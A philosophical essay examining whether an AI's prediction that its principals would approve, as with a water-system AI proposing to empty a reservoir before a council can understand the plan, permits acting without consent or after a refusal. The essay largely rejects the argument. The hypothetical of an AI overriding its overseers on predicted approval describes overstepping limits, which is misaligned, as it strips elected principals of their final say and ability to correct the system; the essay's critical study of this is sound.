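# Hypothetical consent as a license for AI to act on predicted approval

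## The argument and the kinds of consent it relies on

Hypothetical consent is permission that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions, such as being awake or informed. Doctors rely on it when they treat unconscious patients, and political philosophers have used it to explain why a state may rule people who never agreed to be ruled. It also comes up with artificial intelligence, because an AI system may produce plans that its principals cannot understand. A principal is the person or group that an agent, such as an AI or a doctor, acts for.

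Suppose a city has an AI run its water system day to day. After a dry spring leaves the reservoirs low, the AI proposes emptying one reservoir now, sending its water through a main that has stood idle for years, and changing the chemical dosing in four districts over the next nine days. The plan contains several hundred valve movements, most of which make sense only in light of the others. It has to start by six that evening or not at all, and the council's engineers would need weeks to check it. The councillors can read the summary, but they can't tell what will happen to the old lead pipes on the east side or who will lose pressure if the forecast is wrong. The AI predicts from ten years of their votes and minutes that they would approve the plan if they understood it.

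An argument that the AI may go ahead runs like this:

- Premise 1: Where principals cannot grasp a plan's consequences, their actual consent is unavailable or tells us little.
- Premise 2: What they would agree to if they understood can do the work of actual consent.
- Premise 3: A capable enough AI can predict what they would agree to.
- Conclusion: The AI may act on its prediction without asking, or even after a refusal.

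Actual consent means permission that a person gave, in words or by conduct. Premise 3 is a claim about what machines can do, and tests could in principle settle it. Such tests could not settle Premise 2, because even predicting every vote the council would ever cast would not establish whether an uncast vote permits anything.

The conclusion also combines permission to act when the person has not objected with permission to override an objection. The philosopher David Enoch gives an example of each in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). In the first, a doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would surely have agreed if awake. In the second, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unstable. You share no language with him and the interpreter has not yet arrived, so you hold him back against his will because he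 would have changed his plans had he known. The councillors fit neither case very well, because they are awake, speak the language, and can say yes or no before six.

### Consent as a normative power

Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, begins with the example of someone late for a flight who asks to take your car. Once you agree, he no longer has a duty to you to leave the car alone. Taking it may still be wrong for some other reason (perhaps your family needs it more than he does), but it doesn't violate your right. Consent is in this sense a normative power, the ability to change what others may do by choosing to change it.

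According to Renzo, people have this power because it lets them shape their own lives. Without it, anyone who had surgery, or had a neighbour come in to water the plants, would be wronged. He adds that giving permission can matter even when the thing permitted does not. For example, you might lend a friend your car as a gesture of friendship without caring whether they ever drive it. This raises a difficulty for Premise 2, because even if someone correctly predicts that you would have lent the car, you still haven't made the gesture.

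Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to give consent. Some hold that forming the right state of mind is enough, while others hold that the person must also communicate it, or at least try to. Merely hypothetical consent fails on both views, because the person has neither formed that state of mind nor communicated it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is usually considered valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, is sufficiently informed, and chooses voluntarily. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that the person must intend to give consent, and that some agreements, such as an agreement to become a slave, never bind. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, wants AI agents to be able to reason about consent, and his criteria include that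 whoever receives consent must not have misled the person who gives it. This criterion is important for an AI that writes the only summary the councillors will read.

The councillors are competent adults and nobody is threatening them, so the question is whether they understand enough to consent. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) sets out rival views of how much understanding valid consent requires. These range from a grasp of an action's purposes, risks, benefits and alternatives to a rudimentary idea of the action, provided that the other side has taken reasonable steps to disclose the rest. On the undemanding view, a council that knows it is authorising nine days of rerouted water, and has had a fair account of the risks, consents validly even if it doesn't understand the hydraulics, so Premise 1 is false of this council.

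On the demanding view, Premise 1 is quite plausible, and present-day AI agents already raise small versions of the problem. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts who thought that one-off consent suits such agents poorly. In one of their examples, an agent booking a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant that the user might have preferred from the start. The first provider still has the address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers a worse case that a user who approves actions one at a time cannot foresee, in which each action is permissible on its own but the last one completes something the user had forbidden.

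The same work also gives a reason to be careful with Premise 1. Some reviewers saw an ordinary log of what the agent had done, while others saw a display of the same evidence organised around the consequence of the pending action. Reviewers with the display understood more, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, although the sample was too small to settle the difference in approvals. Bad presentation may therefore explain part of people's apparent inability to grasp consequences. Dougherty argues that whoever seeks consent often has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide. A physician who fails to mention that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot use the patient's signature as a defence. It would be odd to let an AI cite the council's confusion as its reason for acting without the council's consent if it could have explained its plan better, or a week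 earlier.

A person's refusal may still count even if they understand too little to give valid consent. The Stanford entry describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Medical practice still forbids the surgeon to strap him to the bed. Julian Savulescu and Joel Feinberg have defended intervention in somewhat similar cases, arguing that such a choice does not express a rational desire or is not really voluntary. Perhaps they are right, but this needs a separate argument. The last clause of the conclusion requires that people's refusals don't count, which doesn't follow from the claim that their consent would tell us little.

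### A burst pipe

People use the word "consent" for several different things, which an example helps to distinguish. Ines is away for a fortnight. Her neighbour Paul sees water running out under her front door, and the only way to the stopcock is through the house.

If Ines told Paul before she left that he should go in if anything went wrong, he has her express consent. If she never mentioned pipes but gave him a key and showed him the stopcock, he has her implied consent, which philosophers often call tacit. Both are actual consent. Simmons counts conduct as implied consent only if it amounts to a morally significant choice, in a setting where it is clear that there is a choice to make. Going on holiday without leaving a note that forbids entry does not meet this requirement.

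Proxy consent is also actual consent, but one person gives it on another's behalf. Suppose Ines has put her sister in charge of the house, and when Paul calls the sister, she tells him to go in. A surrogate likewise consents for an incapacitated patient and, under the standard of substituted judgment, should choose what the patient would have chosen.

In another version of the case, Paul has no key, no instructions and no sister to rely on. Ines's phone is off, and he breaks a window. Any consent he has from her is presumed consent, which people attribute to someone they cannot ask in time. The term is misleading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two possible meanings. The first is that Ines has presumably agreed, which is false. The second is that she would presumably have agreed if anyone had been able to ask her. The grounds for believing this are thin and general: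 most people would agree, and Paul knows nothing to suggest that Ines is different.

Hypothetical consent in the strict sense concerns what Ines herself would agree to, not what most people would. Simmons distinguishes between what she would have agreed to if she had been able to answer, what she could or would have agreed to if pressed, and what a fully rational owner would agree to. He thinks only the first justifies anything by way of consent, and the others are indirect ways of showing that an arrangement is good. By that standard, Paul is fairly safe in relying on Ines's hypothetical consent at the window, but not if he goes on to rip out her lead plumbing because any rational owner would want it gone.

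The water plan falls awkwardly between these versions, because the councillors can answer but lack understanding. "If they understood" might mean these same councillors given one missing fact, or it might mean people so much better informed and quicker-thinking that the present councillors would hardly recognise them. Somewhere between these two readings, an appeal to the council's consent becomes an appeal to the plan's merits.

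When Ines comes home and thanks Paul, she gives him after-the-fact consent, if that counts as consent at all. Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* argues that such consent can affect whether an act was permissible, just as prior consent can, and that it might therefore justify research on emergency patients who could not be asked beforehand. Critics reply that what people give afterwards is forgiveness or approval, and that a right gives little protection if it depends on what its holder may say later. Even if subsequent consent counts, Paul cannot rely on it when he is at the window, because Ines has not given it yet.

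At the window, Paul has only a prediction. Predicted approval is an agent's estimate of what its principal would approve, so it is a fact about Paul rather than Ines. He could be certain she would approve and still be wrong, perhaps because a plumber is already on the way or because she would rather replace every floor than have Paul in the house. Premise 2 concerns what people would actually agree to, while the conclusion lets the AI act on an estimate of it. Someone who accepts Premise 2 must still explain what permits the act when the estimate is wrong, because then there is no hypothetical consent either.

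It also matters whether the estimate is of what a patient would agree to now, if informed, or of what they will be glad of later. The Stanford entry raises the prospect of patients who refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict such patients will be glad to have had. That prediction doesn't establish whether the patient would agree today, if informed, and the treatment may itself produce the gladness.

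### License, evidence and guide

A correct prediction of approval could serve as a license to act, as evidence of what is good for the person, or as a guide to using authority the person has already granted. The argument about the water plan works only if the prediction is a license, meaning that the prediction alone makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the council.

Hypothetical consent can much more easily serve as evidence. Enoch compares this use of it to asking what Jesus would do. People can treat the answer as a sign of what is right without believing that Jesus's doing it would make it right. Likewise, a prediction that the councillors would approve if they understood is a sign that the plan serves something they care about. That is a reason to call an emergency session or to recommend the plan strongly, but it is not permission. Enoch discusses in a note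 a case of Japa Pallikkathayil's that shows the difference. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. Your prediction that he would agree is correct, and it is decent evidence that the loan would barely inconvenience him, but he still has a complaint if you take the book. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what an ideal adviser would want done to the colleague as he actually is, and the advice could well be to wait and ask him.

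People may also withhold consent to something that would benefit them. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds, although survival would be good for her. Her hypothetical refusal may carry moral weight in the doctor's decision, but he would be misled if he took it as evidence about her welfare. So showing that hypothetical answers have authority would not show that they track what is good for people, or vice versa.

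The role of guide is more modest, because someone has already made a decision and the agent only has to carry it out as they meant. Enoch, who credits the example to Peter Railton, describes a composer who seems to have made a mistake in her score. A performer who corrects it arguably respects her decision. But if she is present and insists the note is right, a performer who changes it can no longer claim to be deferring to her.

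Much current work on AI agents uses predictions in this way. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that answers routine requests for data consent from a profile of its user and refers uncertain or high-risk ones back to the user, who can override any decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) had participants make data-sharing decisions for an imagined assistant, to find out which factors such an agent would have to learn. Classifiers that approve an agent's actions in the user's place also belong here if the user has agreed to them. Jenkins and colleagues call it an open question how sure the agent must be before it stops asking. But the user has already settled whether it may decide at all, and the accuracy of its predictions doesn't affect that. Drawing on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends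 that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

Predictions of what someone would approve can guide how an agent uses its authority, but they cannot extend that authority. Suppose Ines gave Paul the key on condition that he ring her sister before spending any money. He has to ring even if he knows she would approve the plumber's quote. Now suppose the council has authorised the AI to balance pressure between districts as it thinks best. For that job it needs a good model of the councillors' wishes, and the more accurate the better. But however accurate the model is, it does not authorise the AI to empty a reservoir. For that step the AI would need Premise 2, and with it an answer to Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

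## Whether an agreement nobody made can permit anything

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to the best-known imaginary agreement in modern political philosophy, which comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles that will govern their society while temporarily unaware of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. He argues that they would choose two. The first gives everyone as much political liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for all, and the second allows inequalities of wealth and power only where these benefit the worst-off. Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that they would choose these principles, but asks why that should be a reason to apply them to people who never took part.

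When people sign a contract, the fact that they signed is a strong reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged what was good for them. If they only would have signed it, there is no such reason. Suppose you own a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody could fairly ask a court on Wednesday to make you sell it for $100 because you would have agreed to on Monday.

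A defender of Premise 2 might answer that this example depends on the owner's ignorance. The owner on Monday knows less than the owner on Wednesday, whereas Premise 2 appeals to councillors who know more than the real ones do. But a similar example works when the hypothetical person knows more. Suppose you have turned down $100 for a painting because you think it is valuable, and the man who made the offer knows that it is a forgery worth $5. He wants it anyway, because his grandmother had the same picture in her kitchen. If you knew what he knows, you would take the money. That still doesn't permit him to take the painting and leave $100 in its place. He would be right about what you would say, and you would be $95 better off, but the painting was yours and he could have told you it was a fake.

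Dworkin does allow an exception. If there is every reason to think an unconscious man would agree to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for giving it. Dworkin argues that the man's will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

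This exception helps the water plan less than it may seem to. The man already has the views he would express if woken, but the councillors would form theirs only after someone explained the hydraulics. If the AI asked them at five o'clock, some would refuse and others would say they had no idea, so their will at that point does not favour the plan. The AI would have a stronger case if every phone in the city were dead and it could predict that the council would say yes based on the summary alone. But it would then be relying on what the councillors would say as they are, while Premise 2 concerns what they would say if they understood.

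Dworkin uses hypothetical reasoning in his own conception of justice, as Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*. But Dworkin rejects the idea that an agreement nobody made has a weaker form of a real agreement's binding force.

According to Enoch, the trouble is that consent is a normative power, and such powers have their usual effects only when someone exercises them. A runner who lost doesn't get the medal just because she would have won under other conditions. If someone complains that you used their property, you can end the matter by showing that they consented. But if you can show only that they would have consented, they can reply that they had the power to permit it and did not use it.

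Dworkin's objection seems to apply to consent as well as contracts, even though contracts bind people and consent often only permits something. In the forgery case, the buyer isn't trying to bind the owner, just as the AI isn't trying to make the council pay for anything. He only wants it to be permissible for him to take the painting, and a decision the owner never made doesn't make it so. If this is right, Premise 2 is false wherever actual consent works as a power that its holder has to use. What people would have agreed to might still matter in some other way.

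### The redundancy objection

A second objection is that the hypothetical agreement is unnecessary, because whatever would have led the person to agree already justifies the act. Dworkin illustrates this with a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. You suggest throwing the hand in, and your opponent refuses because he knows he is about to win. You tell him that he would certainly have agreed to your rule if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. This is a roundabout way of saying that the rule is so obviously fair that only someone with money in the pot could object to it. If he can show that the rule isn't fair, the claim that he would have agreed to it gives you no further argument.

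Sometimes hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good reason. Perhaps your opponent would have accepted your rule only because he badly wanted to play and you would have insisted. He can admit this and still be glad you didn't bring it up. An AI that predicts approval from ten years of votes has a similar problem if the councillors usually voted yes because the meeting had run late and the officials seemed confident. The prediction might be very accurate, but it would give very little reason to favour the plan.

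Enoch turns the objection into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. "Normative Upshot" is his name for whatever moral difference hypothetical consent is supposed to make, such as making a transfusion permissible. "Underlying Reasons" are whatever would lead the person to consent. The argument has five lines:

1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
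3. The in-virtue-of relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

Line 1 is what a defender of hypothetical consent believes, and the critic assumes it to see what follows. To deny line 2, the defender would have to say that the person would consent for no reason. That would be odd, because we imagined the person as conscious, rational or well informed so that they would respond to the relevant considerations.

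Line 3 is easier to question, because "in virtue of" can refer to a cause or to a justification. Suppose a patient would agree to a transfusion only because she believes that donated blood improves one's singing. This belief would cause her to consent, but it wouldn't justify her consent or make the transfusion permissible. Enoch grants this but thinks it helps the defender little, because in many cases the person would consent for good reasons. If a citizen would accept the state's authority because the alternative is a war of all against all, then the prospect of war seems to justify that authority whether or not we appeal to the citizen's hypothetical acceptance.

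If the argument succeeds, an AI that cites the council's hypothetical consent is really claiming that the plan is good for people. To defend that claim, it would have to show how likely the city is to run short if nobody empties the reservoir, what the idle main might carry into people's kitchens, and why the east side's pipes should be the ones put at risk. The engineers could dispute any of these points. If the AI instead says "You would approve if you understood," they can dispute only its picture of the councillors, and it implies that anyone who objects has failed to understand.

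The AI would also need the premise that the reasons for its plan are enough to permit it. Good reasons aren't always enough, as the forgery example shows. Perhaps saving an unconscious patient's life is so important that a doctor needs no other justification. It is less clear that sparing a city some weeks of water restrictions entitles an AI to bypass the body responsible for deciding about them. The redundancy objection therefore replaces Premise 2 with two claims, that the plan is good and that its being good is enough to permit it.

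### Different reasons, same answer

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument as far as line 4 but denies that line 5 follows. He compares it with an argument about the sciences. Biological facts hold in virtue of chemical facts, and chemical facts hold in virtue of physical ones. By transitivity, biological facts hold in virtue of physical facts. If the last step of the Transitivity Argument were valid, we could conclude that chemistry doesn't help explain biology, which is plainly false.

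Suppose that any of three physical structures would make a substance soluble in water, and that some biological process depends on the substance dissolving. The substance has the second structure. We could explain the process by describing this structure, but the description would include detail that makes no difference, because the substance would also have dissolved with the first or third. "It is soluble" is the better explanation because it picks out what the three structures have in common. Philosophers call a property like solubility multiply realisable, meaning that different underlying facts can give rise to it.

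An unconscious patient might have consented to a transfusion because she fears death, does whatever doctors tell her, loves life, has a family that depends on her, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor may not need to know which, just as a signature counts, within limits, whatever the signer's motives. If the transfusion is permissible in roughly all and only the cases in which she would have agreed, whatever her reasons, then the fact that she would have agreed helps make it permissible. Her love of life may be a reason for her to want the transfusion, while the doctor's permission depends on what she would have said.

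Enoch offers this as a way to resist the argument and acknowledges that it isn't yet a positive case for hypothetical consent. The conditional about "all and only" is what critics doubt. He supports it mainly by comparing two unconscious patients. Both would benefit equally from surviving, but the second is the Christian Scientist, who would refuse the transfusion. If only the good of survival mattered, the doctor would have no reason to treat them differently. Enoch isn't sure whether the transfusion would be wrong in the second case, but he is confident that the two cases differ morally.

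Judith Jarvis Thomson, a proponent of the redundancy objection, has suggested that if we shouldn't treat the Christian Scientist, this is because surviving that way would be bad for him. Enoch replies that a believer could accept that survival would be good, all things considered, and still regard the transfusion as forbidden.

However, the comparison better supports relying on hypothetical refusals than on hypothetical approvals. One could hold that doctors may treat unconscious patients because saving lives is important, and that a predicted refusal counts against treatment. On that view, the first patient's hypothetical consent doesn't permit her transfusion. An AI could accept everything said about the two patients and conclude only that it should hold back when it predicts that the council would object.

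Enoch adds that his reply works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. If the man on the way to the unstable bridge would have changed his plans on learning the facts, we don't care why. Hypothetical consent can therefore matter when the condition is "if he had been informed." It may not matter when the condition is "if he had been rational," because if being rational means responding to good reasons, asking what he would have agreed to is already asking what good reasons there are.

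The condition "if they understood" in Premise 2 can be read in two ways, and an AI's reading shows in what it does with a good plan that it expects people to reject. Suppose the AI predicts that the councillors would grasp every detail of the water plan and still turn it down, because an empty reservoir would mean cancelling the regatta. If the AI is relying on their hypothetical consent, it has to drop the plan. If it goes ahead on the grounds that nobody who truly understood would put a regatta first, it is relying on the merits of the plan, and the redundancy objection applies in full.

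The comparison with chemistry also doesn't answer the first objection. Solubility explains why sugar will sweeten your tea, but sugar still in the packet hasn't sweetened anything. Likewise, the councillors' disposition to consent may be real and have a role in moral explanations without having the effect that consenting would have had.

### Will and reason

These objections are harder to avoid when combined. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes will-based theories of consent, which use consent to show that a person's will is engaged in the right way, from reason-based theories, which use it to show that the person has the right kind of reasons. Waldron drew the distinction for another purpose, but Enoch builds a dilemma on it. If hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because of the will, it fails, because it shows only that the person's will would have been engaged. If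 it is supposed to matter because of reasons, it appears to add nothing to those reasons.

The AI's evidence doesn't resolve this dilemma. The councillors did exercise their will in ten years of votes, but on other matters. Treating those votes as a decision about this reservoir would be like treating ten years of lending your neighbour tools as a decision to lend him the car. If the AI uses the votes only as evidence of what the councillors care about, it has an argument for the plan that it could put to them before six o'clock.

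Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter if it is tied closely enough to attitudes the person actually has. He distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say on matters that are one's own to decide, from non-alienation, which is being treated in line with the commitments one identifies with. He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation but never sovereignty.

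Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical consent can't create obligations, a claim she calls the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers agree with it. If someone weeds your garden and then demands $25 because you would have agreed to pay that much, he may be right about what you would have agreed to, but he has no claim on your money. She argues that hypothetical consent theories in moral philosophy were meant to show that people have reason to follow certain principles of their own accord, not to create claims of this kind, and that what people would agree to under suitable conditions can show this. On her account, only the use of force requires actual consent, if consent is what justifies it.

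Stark accordingly criticises the philosopher Thomas Nagel for adapting a theory of T. M. Scanlon's too quickly. On Scanlon's theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for unforced agreement. Nagel thought one could extend this to politics by replacing unforced agreement with enforced conformity. Stark objects that a reason for you to do something doesn't by itself license others to make you do it. A patient may have every reason to have an operation, but if surgeons perform it against her will, she hasn't had it voluntarily.

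Stark also has her own answer to the redundancy objection. On her reading of Rawls, principles are just because people in fair conditions would choose them, and no independent standard of justice exists for the choice to match. The hypothetical agreement is therefore part of the justification. If Rawls's imaginary choosers instead picked the principles because they were already just, we could skip the choosers and look directly at what makes the principles just. Her answer is plausible, if at all, for basic principles in a society whose members disagree about how to live. It doesn't carry over well to reservoirs, because what old pipes release into the water doesn't depend on what anyone would choose, although which districts should bear the risk perhaps does.

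On Stark's view, then, a correct prediction could show that the councillors have reason to adopt the plan, but it would not license the AI to impose it. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, tries to recover some of the binding force that Stark gives up. He argues that showing what someone would consent to, given her core principles, can extend her practical identity, meaning her understanding of who she is and what she stands for. If she then violates the principle, her self-understanding suffers, but she imposes that penalty on herself. Even if a councillor would betray her own principles by voting against the plan, it doesn't follow that anyone else may treat her as having voted for it.

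Writers in law and economics, a field that assesses legal rules by their economic effects, sometimes defend a rule by saying that the people it governs would have agreed to it. The philosopher Daniel Brudney (1991) argues in *Hypothetical consent and moral force* that this defence has no moral force, and he criticises a judge, Frank Easterbrook, for relying on such reasoning in a majority opinion. Brudney doesn't reject hypothetical consent in general, and he uses Rawls and Scanlon to ask when an appeal to it would have force.

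Such a defence can go wrong by confusing what was in people's interest before they knew how things would turn out with what is in their interest now. Dworkin gives the example of a bet. If you hold a ticket on a long shot, it may be in your interest before the race to sell it for twice what you paid. It doesn't follow that someone may take it from you for that sum when your horse is about to win. Likewise, the residents of the east side might have agreed, before knowing where in the city they would live, to any plan that reduced the average risk of shortages, but they now know that they live over the lead pipes. If the AI's "they would agree" means only that the plan has good expected results across the city, the claim doesn't support Premise 2, and the AI should present it as a claim about expected results.

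Arthur Kuflik defends hypothetical consent by lowering the standard it has to meet. As Enoch reports his reply to Thomson, hypothetical consent can be morally relevant even if it is never strictly necessary or sufficient for any moral status. Enoch agrees, and makes a similar point about actual consent. Even if boxing is such a bad practice that punching a willing opponent is wrong, the opponent's willingness surely makes the punch less wrong. Similarly, an AI that empties a reservoir after correctly predicting the council's approval has perhaps done something less bad than one that knew the council would be appalled. But it may still have wronged the council, and Premise 2 requires hypothetical consent to do more than make a wrong less serious.

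Kuflik also connects hypothetical consent with respect for autonomy. Enoch complains that Kuflik doesn't address the obvious difficulty of how going along with a decision that a person should have made, but didn't, can be a way of respecting her authority to make it.

### Refusals that ought not to count

None of these views supports the last part of the argument's conclusion, that the AI may act "even after a refusal". David Estlund's theory of normative consent looks more promising. Everyone agrees that consent can be void, for example if someone gives it at gunpoint. Estlund proposes that a failure to consent can be void too. In *Reply to Commentators* (Estlund 2009), he says that you are under someone's authority only if you have consented to it or if it would have been wrong of you not to. In the second case, the result is the same as if you had consented.

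This is a form of hypothetical consent, because it appeals to what you would have agreed to if you had acted as you should. But it depends little on predictions, because if it would be wrong to refuse, it doesn't matter whether you would have refused. An AI relying on Estlund's theory could therefore do without both Premise 3 and its model of the councillors. It would instead need a moral argument that they have a duty to agree.

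Gopal Sreenivasan's criticism is a version of the redundancy objection. According to Estlund, Sreenivasan holds that whatever facts make it wrong to refuse someone's authority could establish that authority directly, without relying on consent. Estlund replies that Sreenivasan has only pointed out that there might be a simpler theory, and hasn't produced one. As an analogy, he considers the view that you may take someone's car only if you have a contract with them. It would be no objection to that view to say that, on some theory nobody has stated, the facts that led to the contract might have permitted you to take the car without it.

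This is a fair point about how to argue. But the comparison also helps the other side, because the car contract is real. We are confident that the contract matters because we have seen what signing does, and we have no comparable grounds for confidence about consent that someone wrongly failed to give. Enoch suspects, but doesn't claim to have shown, that normative consent is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because its hypothetical condition is moral from the start.

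Estlund thinks the main advantage of his consent theory is its link to the will, because whether people fall under others' authority depends on what they have chosen or ought to choose. But Edmundson (2011) examines the virtues that make consent so powerful in everyday dealings and concludes that consent theories, including Estlund's, have too few of them to justify a duty to obey the state.

Even if Estlund is right, his theory would not give the AI in the water plan permission to open the valves itself. He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require people to act by commanding them, and he stresses that having this power doesn't permit anyone to do anything to anyone. He objects to Sreenivasan's examples because they concern the use of force on people, which normative consent was never meant to justify. Under his theory, the council would at most have a duty to follow the AI's instructions,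 and only if it would be wrong for the council to reject the AI's authority.

Outside questions of authority, a refusal often still binds even when it is wrong. Suppose Ines is home again and Paul asks to borrow her ladder to clear his gutter. She isn't using it, but she says no because she is still annoyed about the window. This is petty, and after what he did for her it may even be wrong, but he can't take the ladder. If a child were stuck on his roof, he could take it because of the danger to the child, and whether Ines had a duty to say yes would hardly matter. An AI that rerouted the water against the council's vote to keep contaminated water from reaching a hospital would be in a similar position, and it would have to show that the water was contaminated.

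## The two interests that consent protects

Whether hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent depends on what actual consent is for. In Enoch's example, water that would have been there in other circumstances doesn't help someone who is thirsty. But it may be legitimate to call an apple in a dark cupboard red because it would look red in good light, depending on why we link colour to how things look. Enoch uses a series of cases to distinguish sovereignty from non-alienation, and with this distinction he explains why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose.

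### Five patients

Five patients each need a blood transfusion to stay alive. Two are awake and refuse it, a Christian Scientist on religious grounds and a man because he is terrified of needles. Two more are unconscious but would refuse if awake, a woman because of her faith and a man because of his fear of needles. The last patient is also unconscious but would gladly have agreed.

Enoch thinks a doctor may give the transfusion to the last patient and to the unconscious man who fears needles. He isn't sure about the other cases, but he is sure that treating a Christian Scientist is more problematic than treating someone who fears needles, whether the patients are conscious or not.

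The difference can't lie in what the two unconscious refusers would say, because both would say no. It can't lie in what they would say if they were rational either, because the cases still seem different if we suppose that he would lose his fear and she would lose her faith. It also doesn't depend on how they would feel afterwards. Her religion might forbid accepting blood but not teach that it is bad to have received it, so she might wake up delighted. Even if both would be upset to find out, Enoch thinks it would be worse to hide the transfusion from her than from him.

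Enoch argues that the woman's refusal comes from something deeper than the man's. He may see his fear of needles as an affliction he would like to be rid of, whereas her faith is part of who she takes herself to be. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Enoch describes this in terms of desires about desires. Both patients want to avoid the transfusion, perhaps equally strongly, but she also wants to have that desire and act on it, while he would rather act on his love of life. If the man faints, the main problem with treating him is gone because nobody has to hold him down, but treating the Christian Scientist after she faints is still an attack on what she stands for.

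An AI that predicts only people's answers would miss how deep a refusal goes. Two councillors might both be certain to vote against the water plan, one because she has campaigned for years against putting the east side at risk and the other because he can't stand the official presenting it. The minutes would record the same vote for both. To learn which refusal goes deeper, the AI would need to know what each councillor thinks of their own reasons.

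Deep commitments and hypothetical consent can also conflict. Suppose a man is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone, but would give in and ask for the transfusion if he thought he was about to die. If he is awake and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctor should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against treating him and his hypothetical consent counts in favour, and Enoch admits he doesn't know what the doctor should do. He suggests that this patient differs both from a believer who would still refuse and from someone with no religious objection. If so, hypothetical consent makes a difference that deep commitments alone don't explain, which is part of his answer to the redundancy objection.

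He finds another case just as hard. A patient badly wants the transfusion but would never agree to it, because she believes her religion forbids her to consent to blood, though not to receive it. Politicians may often be in a similar position. A councillor facing an election might be relieved to find that the AI had sent the water through the old main, though he would never have voted for it. His relief seems a poor reason for the AI to go ahead, because his vote is how the residents hold him responsible.

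### The last word

Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, telling her that he understands the risks and that it's his body. If she still won't pass it, she violates his autonomy by denying him the final say over his own dinner, even though none of his deep commitments concern salt.

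This is the interest in sovereignty, while the case of the unconscious Christian Scientist involves the interest in non-alienation. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains that alienation in his sense isn't a feeling, so people can be alienated by an arrangement that goes against their commitments even if they are content with it. The two interests usually go together, but a state can infringe your sovereignty without alienating you, by forcing on you a policy that fits your principles perfectly.

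Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, because we can treat people in line with what they care about without asking them. It can't protect sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions.

The two interests can conflict, as in the case of the composer who insists that her score has no mistake. The note she defends goes against her deeper musical commitments, which she usually follows. If a performer changed it out of loyalty to those commitments, he would serve her non-alienation at the expense of her sovereignty.

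Enoch thinks that sovereignty matters a great deal in politics. A dictatorship whose every law suited its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, he argues, and he concludes that accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent are hopeless. This counts against the AI in the water plan, whose case is closer to the dictatorship than to the emergency room because it is dealing with an elected body that decides for a city.

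### Sex, a bridge and a borrowed book

If a woman says no to sex, the fact that she would have consented under different conditions never makes it permissible. This is true even if she refuses because of an anxiety she would rather not have. The man who fears needles also refuses because of an anxiety, so depth can't explain why hypothetical consent fails here. Enoch's explanation is that people's interest in having the last word about sex is enormously important. He allows that hypothetical consent may matter when nobody has refused, for example when someone wakes a long-term partner with a touch that would require actual consent in another setting.

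The unstable bridge comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), although Mill doesn't appeal to hypothetical consent. He says holding the man back doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. On Enoch's distinction, you do briefly take the final decision away from him, but you give it back when the interpreter arrives. If he hears the warning and still wants to cross, perhaps because his child is on the other side, respecting his sovereignty means letting go of his arm.

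So the bridge case supports stopping something until a person can decide about it. The water plan would instead take the decision away from the councillors, because once the reservoir is empty they can no longer choose to keep it full. Waiting past six would also settle the matter, since the plan can't start later than that, and this gives the AI good reason to ring the councillors at once. But if the deadline passes while they are still arguing, the AI hasn't overruled anyone.

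In Japa Pallikkathayil's example, lending you the book wouldn't go against anything the absent colleague cares about. But he minds your taking it without asking, because that leaves him out of a decision about his own book. One could call this an interest in sovereignty, but he may also be committed to being asked, and then taking the book would also go against his interest in non-alienation. Enoch similarly says that an ideal adviser who knew you hadn't actually consented would not want you to have sex, because some of people's deepest commitments about sex concern who decides.

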